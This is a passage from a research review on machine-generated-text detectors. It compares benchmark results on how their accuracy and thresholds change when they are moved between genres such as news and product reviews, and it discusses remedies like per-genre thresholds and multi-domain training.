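| Llama-3.1-8B, no training | – | 0.50 on IDMGSP abstracts |

The version of LR-GLTR trained on arXiv abstracts lost more on the scientific abstracts in IDMGSP than on student essays, so detectors can also fail for reasons other than a change of genre. IDMGSP includes text by Galactica, a model absent from the training data, and its abstracts may differ in other ways. RoBERTa's 0.33 is the score a program gets by giving every text the same label when the classes are equal in size. It may have had a threshold problem like the ones above, but Doughman and colleagues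 don't report the AUROC needed to tell.

As the share of adverbs in a text rose, LR-GLTR's F1 fell from 0.4 to 0 for one class and from 0.6 to 0.3 for the other, according to the paper's introduction. Its analysis section describes both as falling to nearly zero. With more named entities, more grammatical objects or longer sentences, F1 fell to zero for human texts and became nearly perfect for machine texts, because above a certain level the detector labelled practically everything as machine-written.

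Some of that collapse could come from the make-up of the groups. According to a footnote, the group with the highest share of nouns contained only machine texts, so its human F1 is zero or undefined however good the detector is. If other extreme groups contained just a few human texts, their scores would be unreliable too.

On the student essays, the arXiv version of LR-GLTR made very few errors on the passages that were hardest to read, but it missed more and more machine text as the passages got easier. It did badly on human essays at every level of difficulty, so the extra errors on easy text were mostly machine essays mistaken for human ones.

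The other detectors had different weaknesses. RoBERTa relied heavily on punctuation and spaces. Binoculars' F1 score fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 for both classes as sentences got longer. Llama made more mistakes on abstracts with fewer named entities. This difference was statistically significant but small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation if Llama was right about as often as it was wrong. LR-GLTR had trouble with human texts that contained many named entities.

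If LR-GLTR behaved the same way on news, reporters would risk having their work flagged as machine-written, because news reports are full of names and have fairly long sentences. Reviews have few names and are mostly easy to read, so the greater danger there would be fake reviews going undetected. But customers who often write "honestly" and "really" could also be wrongly flagged because of their adverbs. All of this is extrapolation from essays and abstracts, where the levels that count as "many names" or "long sentences" may differ from those in news.

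Doughman and colleagues also sorted texts by feature and did not change the features. Abstracts with many names may come from particular fields, be longer, or contain more technical words, and any of these could cause the errors. To show that names cause the errors, one would have to add names to a text or remove them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

### Who pays for the mistakes

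When a threshold is misplaced, who is harmed depends on the direction of the shift. If the invented news rule is applied to 1,000 reviews, 100 of them machine-written, and the baseline level has moved, it flags all or nearly all of the fakes but also 840 of the 900 genuine reviews. A site that deleted everything flagged would be left with about 60 reviews. This would silence honest customers and could remove most of the ratings that small businesses depend on. A reporter whose work is wrongly flagged can be accused of dishonesty, and it is hard for them to prove they wrote it.

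When the scores shift the other way, the detector wrongly accuses few people but misses more machine-written text, which harms those who rely on that text. In the test by Morloher and colleagues, the detector trained on web text wrongly flagged one of 1,199 human articles but passed 1,877 of the 3,597 machine-written ones. On a review site, such errors would hurt shoppers who trust fake praise and firms whose competitors post fake complaints. They are also harder to notice because nobody complains about them, whereas a customer whose review disappears may protest.

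## What have the larger benchmarks measured?

When the large benchmarks test a detector on an unfamiliar domain, the results range from no loss of accuracy to accuracy no better than guessing. None of them trains a detector on product reviews and tests it on news or the reverse. The closest comparison comes from a Chinese benchmark that includes film reviews. Detectors trained on news did fairly well on the reviews, but detectors trained on reviews did much worse on news. Much of that difference may come from the length of the reviews. In an English benchmark, changing the language model that generated the texts often reduced accuracy as much as changing the domain, so genre probably isn't the only cause of any of these losses.

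### Hard domains and wrong training

A detector can score lower on a new domain because it learned the wrong things, or because the new domain is hard for any detector. The XGBoost classifier that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on PAN, for example, fell from an F1 of 96.9 on PAN to 67.2 on COLING, but training on COLING itself would only have raised the second score to 79. If "A on B" is the score of a detector trained on A and tested on B, the fall splits up like this:

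A on A − A on B = (A on A − B on B) + (B on B − A on B)

About 18 points come from COLING being harder, and about 12 from training on the wrong collection. Those 12 points are the transfer loss, the part that matters to anyone who wants to use a news detector on reviews. Calculating it requires the score of a detector trained on the target domain, which several benchmarks lack.

### News and reviews as unfamiliar domains

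*Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on this kind of shift. The 36 teams trained their systems on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested them on news and reviews. The English news came from XSum and the English reviews from Amazon. The organisers gave the beginning of each human text to each of six models (three versions of GPT-3 and three of BLOOM, an open multilingual model). They then removed the shared beginning and cut the human and machine continuations to the same length, so that the systems could not use length to tell them apart. The resulting texts were short, at most about 70 tokens for a review and 100 for a news article.

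Macro F1 on the two unfamiliar genres together was:

| System | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.809 | 0.708 |
| Next-best team | 0.741 | 0.706 |
| Organisers' word and character counts | 0.658 | 0.624 |
| Organisers' fine-tuned language model | 0.571 | 0.685 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A simple classifier using counts of words and character sequences beat a fine-tuned language model by almost nine points in English but lost to it by six in Spanish, so neither approach is reliably better. The system that won in both languages combined word probabilities from several versions of GPT-2 with word frequencies, grammar errors and the internal representations of other language models. Its builders were the only team that tested their system on unfamiliar topics before submitting it, which may have helped them choose features that transfer.

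The systems did better on reviews than on news in both languages. On news, their mean macro F1 was below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, though Sarvazyan and colleagues show the split by genre only in a chart without printed values. The systems generally flagged too many texts, which is enough to push macro F1 below 0.5 even if they ranked the news articles no worse than chance.

Every system in CLIN33, the competition that Fivez and colleagues organised, did worse on reviews than on news. Training data could explain why AuTexTification had the opposite result, because its training set included tweets, which are short and informal like reviews, but nothing resembling a news report. The machine-written reviews also differed. For CLIN33, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rewrote real reviews in the style of other customers, while the older models in AuTexTification only continued a review from its opening.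 None of the AuTexTification systems trained on news or reviews, so its results can't be used to calculate a transfer loss for either genre.

People found news harder too. Five annotators, four Spanish and one Italian, classified the same 40 texts in each language, half news and half reviews. Most did worse than chance on news and better than chance on reviews, especially in English. Some said the machine-written reviews made many general points in short sentences, while customers wrote about a few specific things. But with only 20 texts per genre, someone who is guessing will often score 11 points above or below 50%, and asking more people about the same texts doesn't help much with that. All the machine texts came from BLOOM, and the advantage on reviews seems unlikely to hold with newer models, since Meng and colleagues' participants could not recognise Amazon reviews by o1.

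*MAGE* also treats news and reviews as unfamiliar domains, but it has the comparison that AuTexTification lacks. Its researchers trained Longformer on all ten domains together, then trained ten more versions with one domain left out of each. The results are averages over the ten domains:

| Longformer | Human texts recognised | Machine texts caught | Average of the two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
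| Trained on all ten domains | 82.8% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.99 |
| Test domain left out | 38.1% | 98.8% | 68.4% | 0.93 |
| Left out, threshold adjusted | 82.9% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.93 |

The whole loss comes from human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written, whose share rises from 17% to 62%, while the detector catches slightly more machine texts than before. The three domains with the most of these errors include both news domains, XSum and TLDR, but not Yelp; the third is a collection of very short stories. *MAGE* attributes the errors to the low perplexity of human texts in these domains, meaning that their wording is unusually predictable, and Longformer tends to classify predictable text as machine-written. The linear classifier in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* also had much more trouble with unseen TLDR than with unseen Yelp, but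 it lost little on XSum. Predictable wording may therefore be more of a problem for fine-tuned models than for classifiers that use counted features.

To adjust the threshold, the researchers used 0.1% of the labelled data from each left-out domain, which was just four texts for Reddit opinions. They averaged the ten resulting thresholds and applied the average everywhere, which recovered 13 of the 22 points. Every test domain contributed to the average, so the test wasn't fully blind. However, the gain was similar on four new datasets with text by GPT-4, including CNN news and IMDb film reviews. The average share of texts labelled correctly across the four rose from 75.8% to 86.5%.

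Weaker detectors lost less because their scores were already closer to chance. FastText, a classifier that counts word pairs, fell from 78.8% to 63.5% when the test domain was missing from its training data. GLTR, which relies on word predictability, went from 55.4% to 56.5%, barely better than guessing both times. A small loss therefore counts in a detector's favor only if it scored well on familiar text.

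### Training on reviews and testing on news

Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, tested both directions, though in Chinese and with film reviews. Their human texts include 3,000 news articles that the portal Sina published between 2005 and 2011, and 2,960 short reviews of 28 films from Douban, a review site. For the test across genres they fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on one genre at a time. Each detector saw machine text from only one model, GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, in both training and testing, so the generating model stayed the same when the genre changed. The AUROCs were:

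| Trained on → tested on | GPT-4o, small | GPT-4o, large | Qwen2.5, small | Qwen2.5, large | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News → news | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.993 | 0.976 |
| Film reviews → news | 0.583 | 0.808 | 0.741 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
| Question answering → news | 0.926 | 0.949 | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| Film reviews → film reviews | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| News → film reviews | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.878 | 0.949 | 0.943 |
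| Question answering → film reviews | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Detectors trained on film reviews lose an average of 0.23 AUROC when tested on news, but those trained on news lose only 0.06 on film reviews. Changing the detection threshold would not recover these losses, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Qing and colleagues suggest that film reviews are too stylised and opinionated for a detector to learn anything general from them.

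Length looks like a stronger candidate.

 

The human film reviews average 125 characters, with a standard deviation of 14.5, while GPT-4o's average 176 (standard deviation 26) and Qwen2.5's 178 (35). If lengths follow bell curves, a detector that looks only at length would have an AUROC on GPT-4o's film reviews of

Φ((176 − 125) / √(26² + 14.5²)) ≈ 0.96

and on Qwen2.5's of about 0.92. On news the same calculation gives only 0.74 and 0.58. A detector trained on film reviews can therefore get most of the way by learning that long means machine, and then has little use for that rule on news. It may not even be able to apply it. The detectors read at most 512 tokens, and RoBERTa's English tokeniser usually breaks a Chinese character into two or more pieces, so they probably never reach the end of most news articles.

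Qing and colleagues argue that length alone can't identify machine text, because some models write more than people and others less. That holds for the collection as a whole but not for film reviews, where all nine models wrote longer texts on average than the human reviewers. The collection also includes answers from Zhihu, a site where ordinary users often write very informally, but these are about as long as the news articles. Detectors trained on the answers lost only 0.04 when tested on news. If informal style were the main obstacle, one would expect a larger loss.

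The prompts may also have made the film reviews easier to recognise. In a published example, GPT-4o's prompt was to write a viewing guide to the animated film *Your Name* for people who haven't seen it. The model recommends the film to teenagers and adults and suggests reading up on Shinto. The human reviewer describes seeing the film with a roommate after the roommate's exams and finding it less moving than expected. A detector trained on pairs like this partly learns to tell a guide from a review, which doesn't help it detect machine-written news.

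### Why the benchmarks disagree about what to train on

In C-ReD, detectors trained on question answering did best on the other genres. Their AUROC, averaged over the four detectors and the four other genres, was 0.93, against 0.88 after training on news and 0.80 after training on film reviews, the lowest of the five. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) got a different order in *C-HAT-Bench*, which uses another set of Chinese texts. Its genres are news, law, question answering, encyclopedia articles and literature, with no reviews. They trained the Chinese detector AIGC-detector-zhv2 on one genre at a time. After training on news, its accuracy on the other genres averaged 87.45% and ranged from 86.1% to 88.6%. After training on question answering, its accuracy averaged 79.9% and fell to 61.8% on law.

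Both groups explain their results by the genres themselves. Qing and colleagues describe question answering as fluent and dense with information, so what a detector learns from it should apply to other genres. Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on it learns patterns tied to questions and answers, while news has a broader vocabulary. Both explanations came after the results, and they support opposite conclusions. The two benchmarks also took their news from the same archive and their answers from the same Zhihu collection, so the human writing in these genres can hardly differ between them.

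Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test genres. Without law, the average for question answering in C-HAT-Bench rises to about 86%, close to the figure for news. C-ReD has no legal texts but has film reviews, which the detectors trained on question answering classified almost perfectly. A single detector also lowers the average for news in C-ReD. The small RoBERTa trained on Qwen2.5's news averaged 0.74 on the other genres, while the other three news detectors averaged 0.93. The counterparts of those three trained on question answering averaged 0.95. Individual training runs can also give erratic results. One of the large detectors trained on academic writing scored 0.74 on academic writing but 0.94 on news, so differences of a few hundredths between training genres are probably not worth interpreting.

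The accuracies in C-HAT-Bench are also somewhat higher than a user without labelled texts from the new genre would get. For each pair of genres, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the labelled test texts, so their figures leave out the threshold errors that dominated in MAGE.

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, also name question answering as the best training domain, this time in English. Their question-answering texts come from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and their other English domains are Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts from arXiv, and PeerRead, a collection of peer reviews of scientific papers. In most domains, human texts had to have at least 1,000 characters, which would exclude nearly every product review. M4 includes news only in Bulgarian, Indonesian and Urdu, so any comparison with the English domains would also be a comparison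 between languages. Even within news, a multilingual detector trained on Bulgarian texts had an accuracy of 92.6% on Indonesian texts but only 64.9% on Urdu texts.

M4 is still useful because it repeats the same transfers with several detectors and models. The table shows accuracy on Reddit answers for two fine-tuned models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA was originally trained to spot words that another model had replaced, a task close to detecting machine text.

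| Detector | Trained on | ChatGPT's answers | text-davinci-003's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Reddit | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| RoBERTa | arXiv | 95.9% | 54.4% |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| ELECTRA | Reddit | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| ELECTRA | arXiv | 76.7% | 52.7% |
| ELECTRA | Wikipedia | 96.6% | 87.9% |

In each column, the training and test texts come from the same model. RoBERTa trained on Wikipedia was useless on Reddit, but ELECTRA trained on Wikipedia detected ChatGPT's Reddit answers slightly better than ELECTRA trained on Reddit. Training RoBERTa on arXiv worked very well for ChatGPT and hardly at all for text-davinci-003. The ranking of training genres therefore depends on both the detector and the generating model.

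The direction of the errors varies as well. RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles identified only 0.2% of ChatGPT's Reddit answers because it labeled almost everything human. Trained on text-davinci-003's abstracts, it identified 99.8% of that model's Reddit answers but also flagged most of the human ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors in unfamiliar conditions tend to mistake machine text for human text, but Longformer in MAGE made the opposite mistake. Neither benchmark justifies assuming that a detector moved from news to reviews will make the less harmful kind of error.

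### Genre, model, length, prompt or cleaning?

The generating model is the easiest rival cause to compare with genre, because Wang and colleagues varied both. They trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts from human ones. They then tested them on ChatGPT's texts in four other domains, and on arXiv abstracts by three other models (text-davinci-003, Cohere and BLOOMz). Averaging their published accuracies gives:

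| Detector | ChatGPT, arXiv | ChatGPT, four new domains | Three new models, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 99.7–100% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| ELECTRA | 93.5–98.2% | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| GLTR (word predictability) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 75.9% |
| Style counts | 100% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Features from fake-news research | 97.2% | 72.9% | 55.0% |

Where the first column has a range, the two sets of tests gave slightly different scores. Only RoBERTa's score clearly fell more when the domain changed than when the model that wrote the text changed. The scores for ELECTRA and the style counts, which include punctuation and sentence length, fell about equally with both changes. The other two fell more with a change of model, even when BLOOMz, the model whose text was least like the others', was left out. If a news detector is used on reviews by a model it wasn't trained on, as usually happens in practice,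 its accuracy alone doesn't show which change caused the errors.

C-ReD shows something similar for detectors that need no training. Plain log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.83 on film reviews and 0.74 on news. Within news, it ranged from 0.45 for text by DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for text by GPT-3.5, so the gap between models was several times the gap between the two genres.

Short texts are harder to classify, but shortness alone may lower accuracy only modestly. Wang and colleagues cut arXiv abstracts down in steps and trained a new detector for each length. Accuracy fell from 99.0% for full abstracts to 94.5% for their first 125 characters, about 20 words, which is shorter than the average Amazon review. However, the machine texts came from ChatGPT in 2023, and each detector was trained on texts of the length it was tested on. The experiment doesn't measure how much more accuracy would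 fall if a detector trained on long news articles were applied to short reviews. The film reviews in C-ReD suggest that a difference in length between human and machine texts can do more harm than shortness itself, because the detector can learn to classify by length, which fails elsewhere. C-HAT-Bench reduces this risk by rejecting machine texts more than 1.4 times as long as their human source. GPT-4o's average film review in C-ReD is just over that limit.

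The effect of the prompt seems to depend on whether the detector was trained on similar text. When Qing and colleagues simplified their prompts for academic writing, the AUROC of their fine-tuned detectors fell by only 0.01 to 0.04. Yang and colleagues found much larger effects on ready-made detectors when they added the key content of a human text and the conventions of its genre to a prompt that had contained only the task. The AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Binoculars and from 0.88 to 0.65 for a Longformer detector. Kirichenko's Russian experiment with reworded prompts is consistent with this.

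Prompt detail matters for comparisons of news and reviews because researchers rarely give a model equally detailed prompts for both, and the prompts in CLIN33 were very different. Detection also depends on how the model took part in the writing. On texts made from the same human sources, the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.87 when a model continued a text after its first 30 tokens, and 0.63 when a model lightly polished the complete text.

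Data cleaning is the least studied of these causes, and none of the benchmarks compares cleaned with uncleaned text. MAGE and C-ReD both remove line breaks, so their detectors can't use the number of paragraphs, the most influential feature in Pudasaini and colleagues' analysis of COLING. Qing and colleagues also restored missing punctuation in the human film reviews. This removes a sign of careless writing, so a detector trained on the cleaned reviews may never learn what real ones look like. Incomplete cleaning, by contrast, makes detection too easy, because a detector can then score well on differences in source alone, as it could have in Kirichenko's collection.

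There is still some evidence of a genuine genre effect. *MAGE* counts the corrections a grammar program made to each text. On Yelp reviews, machine text needed no more corrections than human text, and in some informal domains it needed fewer. On XSum news articles, human text needed fewer. A detector that learned from news to associate good grammar with human writing could therefore misclassify reviews, even if the same models generated the machine text in both domains. But most of the models in MAGE are small by today's standards, and a current one would probably make few grammar mistakes in either genre.

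Isolating the effect of genre would require cutting news and reviews to the same lengths, using the same models and equally detailed prompts, cleaning both in the same way, and training on each genre and testing on the other. None of these benchmarks does all of that. The table gives the transfer loss where a score for training on the target domain is available, and lists what changed besides the genre.

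| Test | Trained on target | Trained elsewhere | Loss | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → news, Qing and colleagues (AUROC) | 0.976 | 0.750 | 0.226 | Length, prompts |
| News → film reviews, Qing and colleagues (AUROC) | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.057 | Length, prompts |
| Question answering → news, Qing and colleagues (AUROC) | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.038 | Prompts |
| Nine domains → the tenth, *MAGE* (average share correct) | 90.5% | 68.4% | 22.1 points, or 8.7 with a new threshold | Length, mix of prompts |
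| Tweets, how-to and legal texts → news and reviews, Sarvazyan and colleagues (macro F1) | – | 0.809 at best | – | Prompts |
| Question answering → law, Yang and colleagues (accuracy) | – | 61.8% | – | Subject matter; threshold fitted to the test texts |
| arXiv → Reddit, ChatGPT, RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues (accuracy) | 89.7% | 95.9% | Gain of 6.2 points | Prompts |
| arXiv → Reddit, text-davinci-003, RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues (accuracy) | 93.6% | 54.4% | 39.2 points | Prompts |
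| ChatGPT → text-davinci-003, style counts, Wang and colleagues (accuracy) | 97.4% | 71.0% | 26.4 points | Model and prompts; the genre stayed the same |
| PAN → COLING, Pudasaini and colleagues (F1) | 79 | 67.2 | About 12 points | Mix of genres, sources, layout |

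## What reduces the loss, and do current detectors still show it?

Setting a separate threshold for each genre takes the least work and is probably the most effective remedy for a detector that already ranks texts well. Training on both genres also works, but most of the evidence comes from tests on those same genres. Methods that look for features stable across domains have gained a few points on unseen domains, though not in tests that pair news with product reviews. The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on either genre if each genre has its own threshold. With one threshold for all texts, even the strongest of these detectors seems to miss many more machine-written reviews than machine-written news articles.

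### Training on many genres

A detector trained on many human reviews is less likely to mistake a reviewer's style for a machine's. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides data for this kind of training. It covers eight domains, including BBC news and IMDb film reviews but not product reviews. It contains human texts from these domains and over six million machine texts by 11 models, which received only a title, such as a headline or the name of a film.

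Nine teams competed at the COLING 2025 conference to detect RAID's machine texts. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, scored each system by the share of machine texts it caught at a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, with a separate threshold for each domain. The winning team, from the technology company Leidos, fine-tuned a small version of RoBERTa. Mobin and Islam (2025), in *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3*, combined two RoBERTa detectors and trained on about a tenth of the data, or some 518,000 texts.

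| System | News | Film reviews | All eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos, best version | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Pangram | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Mobin and Islam | 87.5% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Binoculars, not trained on RAID | 80.7% | 78.0% | 79.0% |

The top two systems almost closed the gap between news and reviews. But covering all the genres doesn't guarantee a good result, since Mobin and Islam's system beat Binoculars by less than four points. Part of the remaining gap may come from a shortage of human reviews, since the training data had 943 of them, compared with 1,780 human news articles. Leidos gave the scarce human texts more weight, which raised one classifier from 96.2% to 98.6% on reviews but lowered another from 96.5% to 95.9%.

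Every domain and every model in the test also appeared in the training data. The scores show that one detector can handle eight genres at once, but they give little evidence of how it would do on a ninth. A 30-word Amazon review of a kettle would still be new to a detector whose only training reviews were of films. Dugan and colleagues warn that detectors still do poorly on unseen domains and models.

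Formatting may also have made the competition too easy. RAID's machine-written recipes had numbered steps, for example, while the human ones didn't. When the organisers removed the worst of these differences and retrained a RoBERTa detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

Another approach is to make the machine-written half of the training data harder to recognise. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) uses machine texts altered to read more like human writing, which lowered the AUROC of existing detectors by an average of 8.13%. Training detectors on these texts raised AUROC on outside collections by 4.60%. The gain is useful, but somebody has to generate new training texts whenever the models change.

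### A separate threshold for each genre

Counts in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) show how badly a threshold set on news can fit reviews. Jabarian and Imas took human texts from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write counterparts of similar length. The machine figures below are averages over the four models. The reading grade estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached, so a higher number means a harder text.

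| Human / machine average | News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.87 |
| Reading grade | 11.0 / 14.7 | 7.4 / 12.3 |

Machine writing shifts vocabulary and reading grade in the same directions in both genres, but the baseline levels differ, so thresholds set on news can misclassify reviews. A vocabulary threshold halfway between human and machine news would be 0.65, which would label the typical human review as machine-written. A reading-grade threshold set the same way would be about 12.8, which would label the typical machine-written review as human.

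These counts also go against the older finding that machine-written news has a less varied vocabulary. GPT-4.1's articles had a higher ratio than the journalists' (0.66 against 0.62) at almost exactly the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to keep the original's content but avoid its wording.

To set a threshold for one genre, one runs the detector on human texts from that genre and picks the score that only a tolerable share of them exceed. Dugan and colleagues did this for 12 ready-made detectors, allowing 5% false positives in each domain. Five of them show how much the results vary:

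| Detector | Threshold for news | Threshold for reviews | Machine news caught | Machine reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.022 | 0.997 | 88.0% | 14.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | 0.987 | 0.371 | 45.1% | 65.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.077 | 0.097 | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.375 | 0.461 | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.047 | 0.070 | 58.1% | 70.5% |

Binoculars and Originality.ai do about equally well on news and product reviews once each genre has its own threshold. For RADAR, the new threshold keeps false positives on human reviews to 5%, but the detector then flags only 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews, which makes it nearly useless on that genre. Human reviews are therefore more likely than ChatGPT's to get RADAR's most machine-like scores.

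The method needs only human texts, but it needs a fair number of them. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the rate measured on n texts will usually fall within about

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of it. With 200 texts and a rate of 5%, the margin is three percentage points, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of human reviews might really flag 2% or 8%. Pinning down a rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,600 texts. Old reviews are a cheap source, because nobody was posting ChatGPT's work in 2019, although customers' habits may have changed since. To find out how many fakes the threshold catches, one also needs machine texts.

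A review site already knows that its texts are reviews. A general-purpose detector has to guess, as two of the CLIN33 systems did, and it can guess wrong. In the earlier invented example with sentence lengths, the right threshold gave 77% accuracy and the other genre's threshold 53%. If the detector guesses the genre correctly for a share q of the texts, then

accuracy = 77% × q + 53% × (1 − q)

If the detector guesses the genre correctly 96% of the time (q = 96%), the rate that the Elsevier team reported for its genre classifier, its accuracy is 76%. A single threshold of 16.5 words would give 66% on both genres, so guessing the genre improves accuracy as long as the guess is right more than about 54% of the time. The errors are unevenly distributed, though, and a genuine review that the detector takes for news has a 93% chance of being flagged.

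### Training for features that hold across domains

A new threshold leaves the detector's ranking of texts as it was. Several groups have tried to improve the ranking by making the detector ignore whatever changes between domains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MGT-Prism*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, do this with a Fourier transform. The transform rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. A year of daily temperatures, for instance, would have a strong slow wave for the seasons and many weaker fast ones for the weather. For a series x of N numbers, the strength and position of wave k come from

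X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0 … N − 1

where k is the number of times the wave repeats over the whole series.

MGT-Prism starts from the numbers with which RoBERTa represents a text, and transforms them into waves. It then deletes the slowest ones, which Liu and colleagues associate with topic and overall style. It rescales the remaining waves so that their average strength matches that of the training set, turns them back into ordinary numbers and classifies the text. Training minimises two penalties at once:

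total loss = classification loss + alignment loss

The alignment loss is high when two human texts, or two machine texts, have very different waves. It is also high when a human text and a machine text have similar ones. Reducing this loss pushes the detector to represent a human story and a human abstract in much the same way.

The researchers trained each detector on 1,000 texts and left out one kind of writing at a time. The F1 scores on the missing kind were:

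| Unseen domain | RoBERTa | Binoculars | MGT-Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Question answering | 93.0 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Scientific writing | 61.9 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Stories | 98.0 | 90.9 | 98.9 |
| Average | 86.3 | 89.9 | 92.5 |

The average gain over plain RoBERTa is six points, but about two thirds of it comes from scientific writing, where results varied a lot between training runs. Binoculars did better there without any training. None of the four domains is news. The opinion domain probably includes Yelp reviews, because MAGE, one of the two sources, groups them with posts from a Reddit debating forum.

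It is less clear that the method works for the reason given. Liu and colleagues number the waves from 0 to 384, which fits the 768 numbers in a single RoBERTa vector better than it fits the words of a text. The order of those numbers is arbitrary, so a slow wave across them has no obvious connection with topic. In a test on unseen language models, a detector using only the slow waves still had an F1 of 83.2, barely below the 84.6 of a detector using all the waves. Deleting the slow waves improved results by about two points, and all the steps together improved them by five. *WaveDetect* (2026) applies a related transform to the series of word probabilities in a text, where slow and fast have a clearer meaning, and reports better results than earlier detectors on RAID and under domain shift.

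Such methods can also fail completely. One team in the RAID competition used domain-adversarial training, which penalises a detector when a second program can identify a text's domain from the detector's internal features. The system caught 3.2% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones, which is worse than guessing. A result this poor may well come from a mistake in the system rather than a flaw in the method.

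Choosing vocabulary features is a simpler way to look for stability. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern Recognition Letters*, use a neural network to combine linguistic richness with a measure of how word pairs are dispersed. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, cites their work and tests a similar idea in PAN, a yearly series of text-analysis competitions. In one task, systems trained on solutions to mathematical problems had to recognise machine-written solutions in other subjects, mainly business and finance. Condrey removed features that never occurred outside mathematics and added seven vocabulary measures, such as the share of words that occur only once. These measures raised macro F1 by 0.172 on held-out mathematics but by only 0.009 on the competition's test, where the classifier scored 0.69.

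Condrey calls such features domain-invariant because they have a meaningful value for every text. That is a weak test, since sentence length also has a value for every text, yet its signal in news has reversed between base models and chat models. A better test is whether the difference between human and machine writing stays the same, and here it evidently didn't.

Asking two large models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge each solution worked much better. Condrey accepted their answer when they agreed and used the feature classifier when they didn't, which gave a score of 0.85. This method requires two model calls per text and may not carry over to reviews, since the general-purpose models that Meng and colleagues tried did no better than people at spotting fake Amazon reviews.

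In PAN's main detection task, which covers essays, news and fiction, Condrey combined a fine-tuned model, a word-count classifier and 44 features chosen to work in any genre. The system had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.979 on the previous year's test. The score isn't split by genre, and there is no score for the system without the 44 features, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

### Commercial detectors on news and reviews

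Jabarian and Imas offer the clearest independent comparison. They tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an old RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. Their collection included 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, each with a counterpart by each of the four models. The first figure in each cell is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of machine texts missed, averaged over the models:

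| Detector | News (460 words) | Amazon reviews (80 words) | Restaurant reviews (133 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.4% | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% / 0.8% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 4.0% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 78% / 10% | 31% / 34% | 52% / 24% |

All three commercial detectors did slightly worse on reviews, but in a sample of 200 Amazon reviews, a single review accounts for 0.5%. The old RoBERTa detector did worse on news. Its AUROC averaged 0.72 on Amazon reviews and 0.43 on news, so it tended to rank human news articles as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

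These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same texts they tested on. Pangram's scores run from 0 to 1, and its threshold was 0.24 for news, 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, a score at which few users would call a text machine-written.

They also tried fixed thresholds, but reported those errors for all genres together. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine texts, depending on the model. The misses can be roughly split by genre using the average scores. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, and human texts score close to 0, then the average machine score minus the average human score is about the share of machine texts that Pangram catches. On that assumption, it missed about 14% of machine-written restaurant reviews, 6%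 of Amazon reviews and 1% of news articles. The same estimate for all six genres adds up to 141 missed texts, close to the 153 that the reported rates imply.

The genre gap probably persists in the best tool when it uses a single threshold, with the tool missing more machine-written reviews rather than wrongly flagging more human ones. Length can't fully explain the gap, because Pangram seems to have missed more than twice as large a share of the restaurant reviews as of the Amazon reviews, even though the restaurant reviews were longer.

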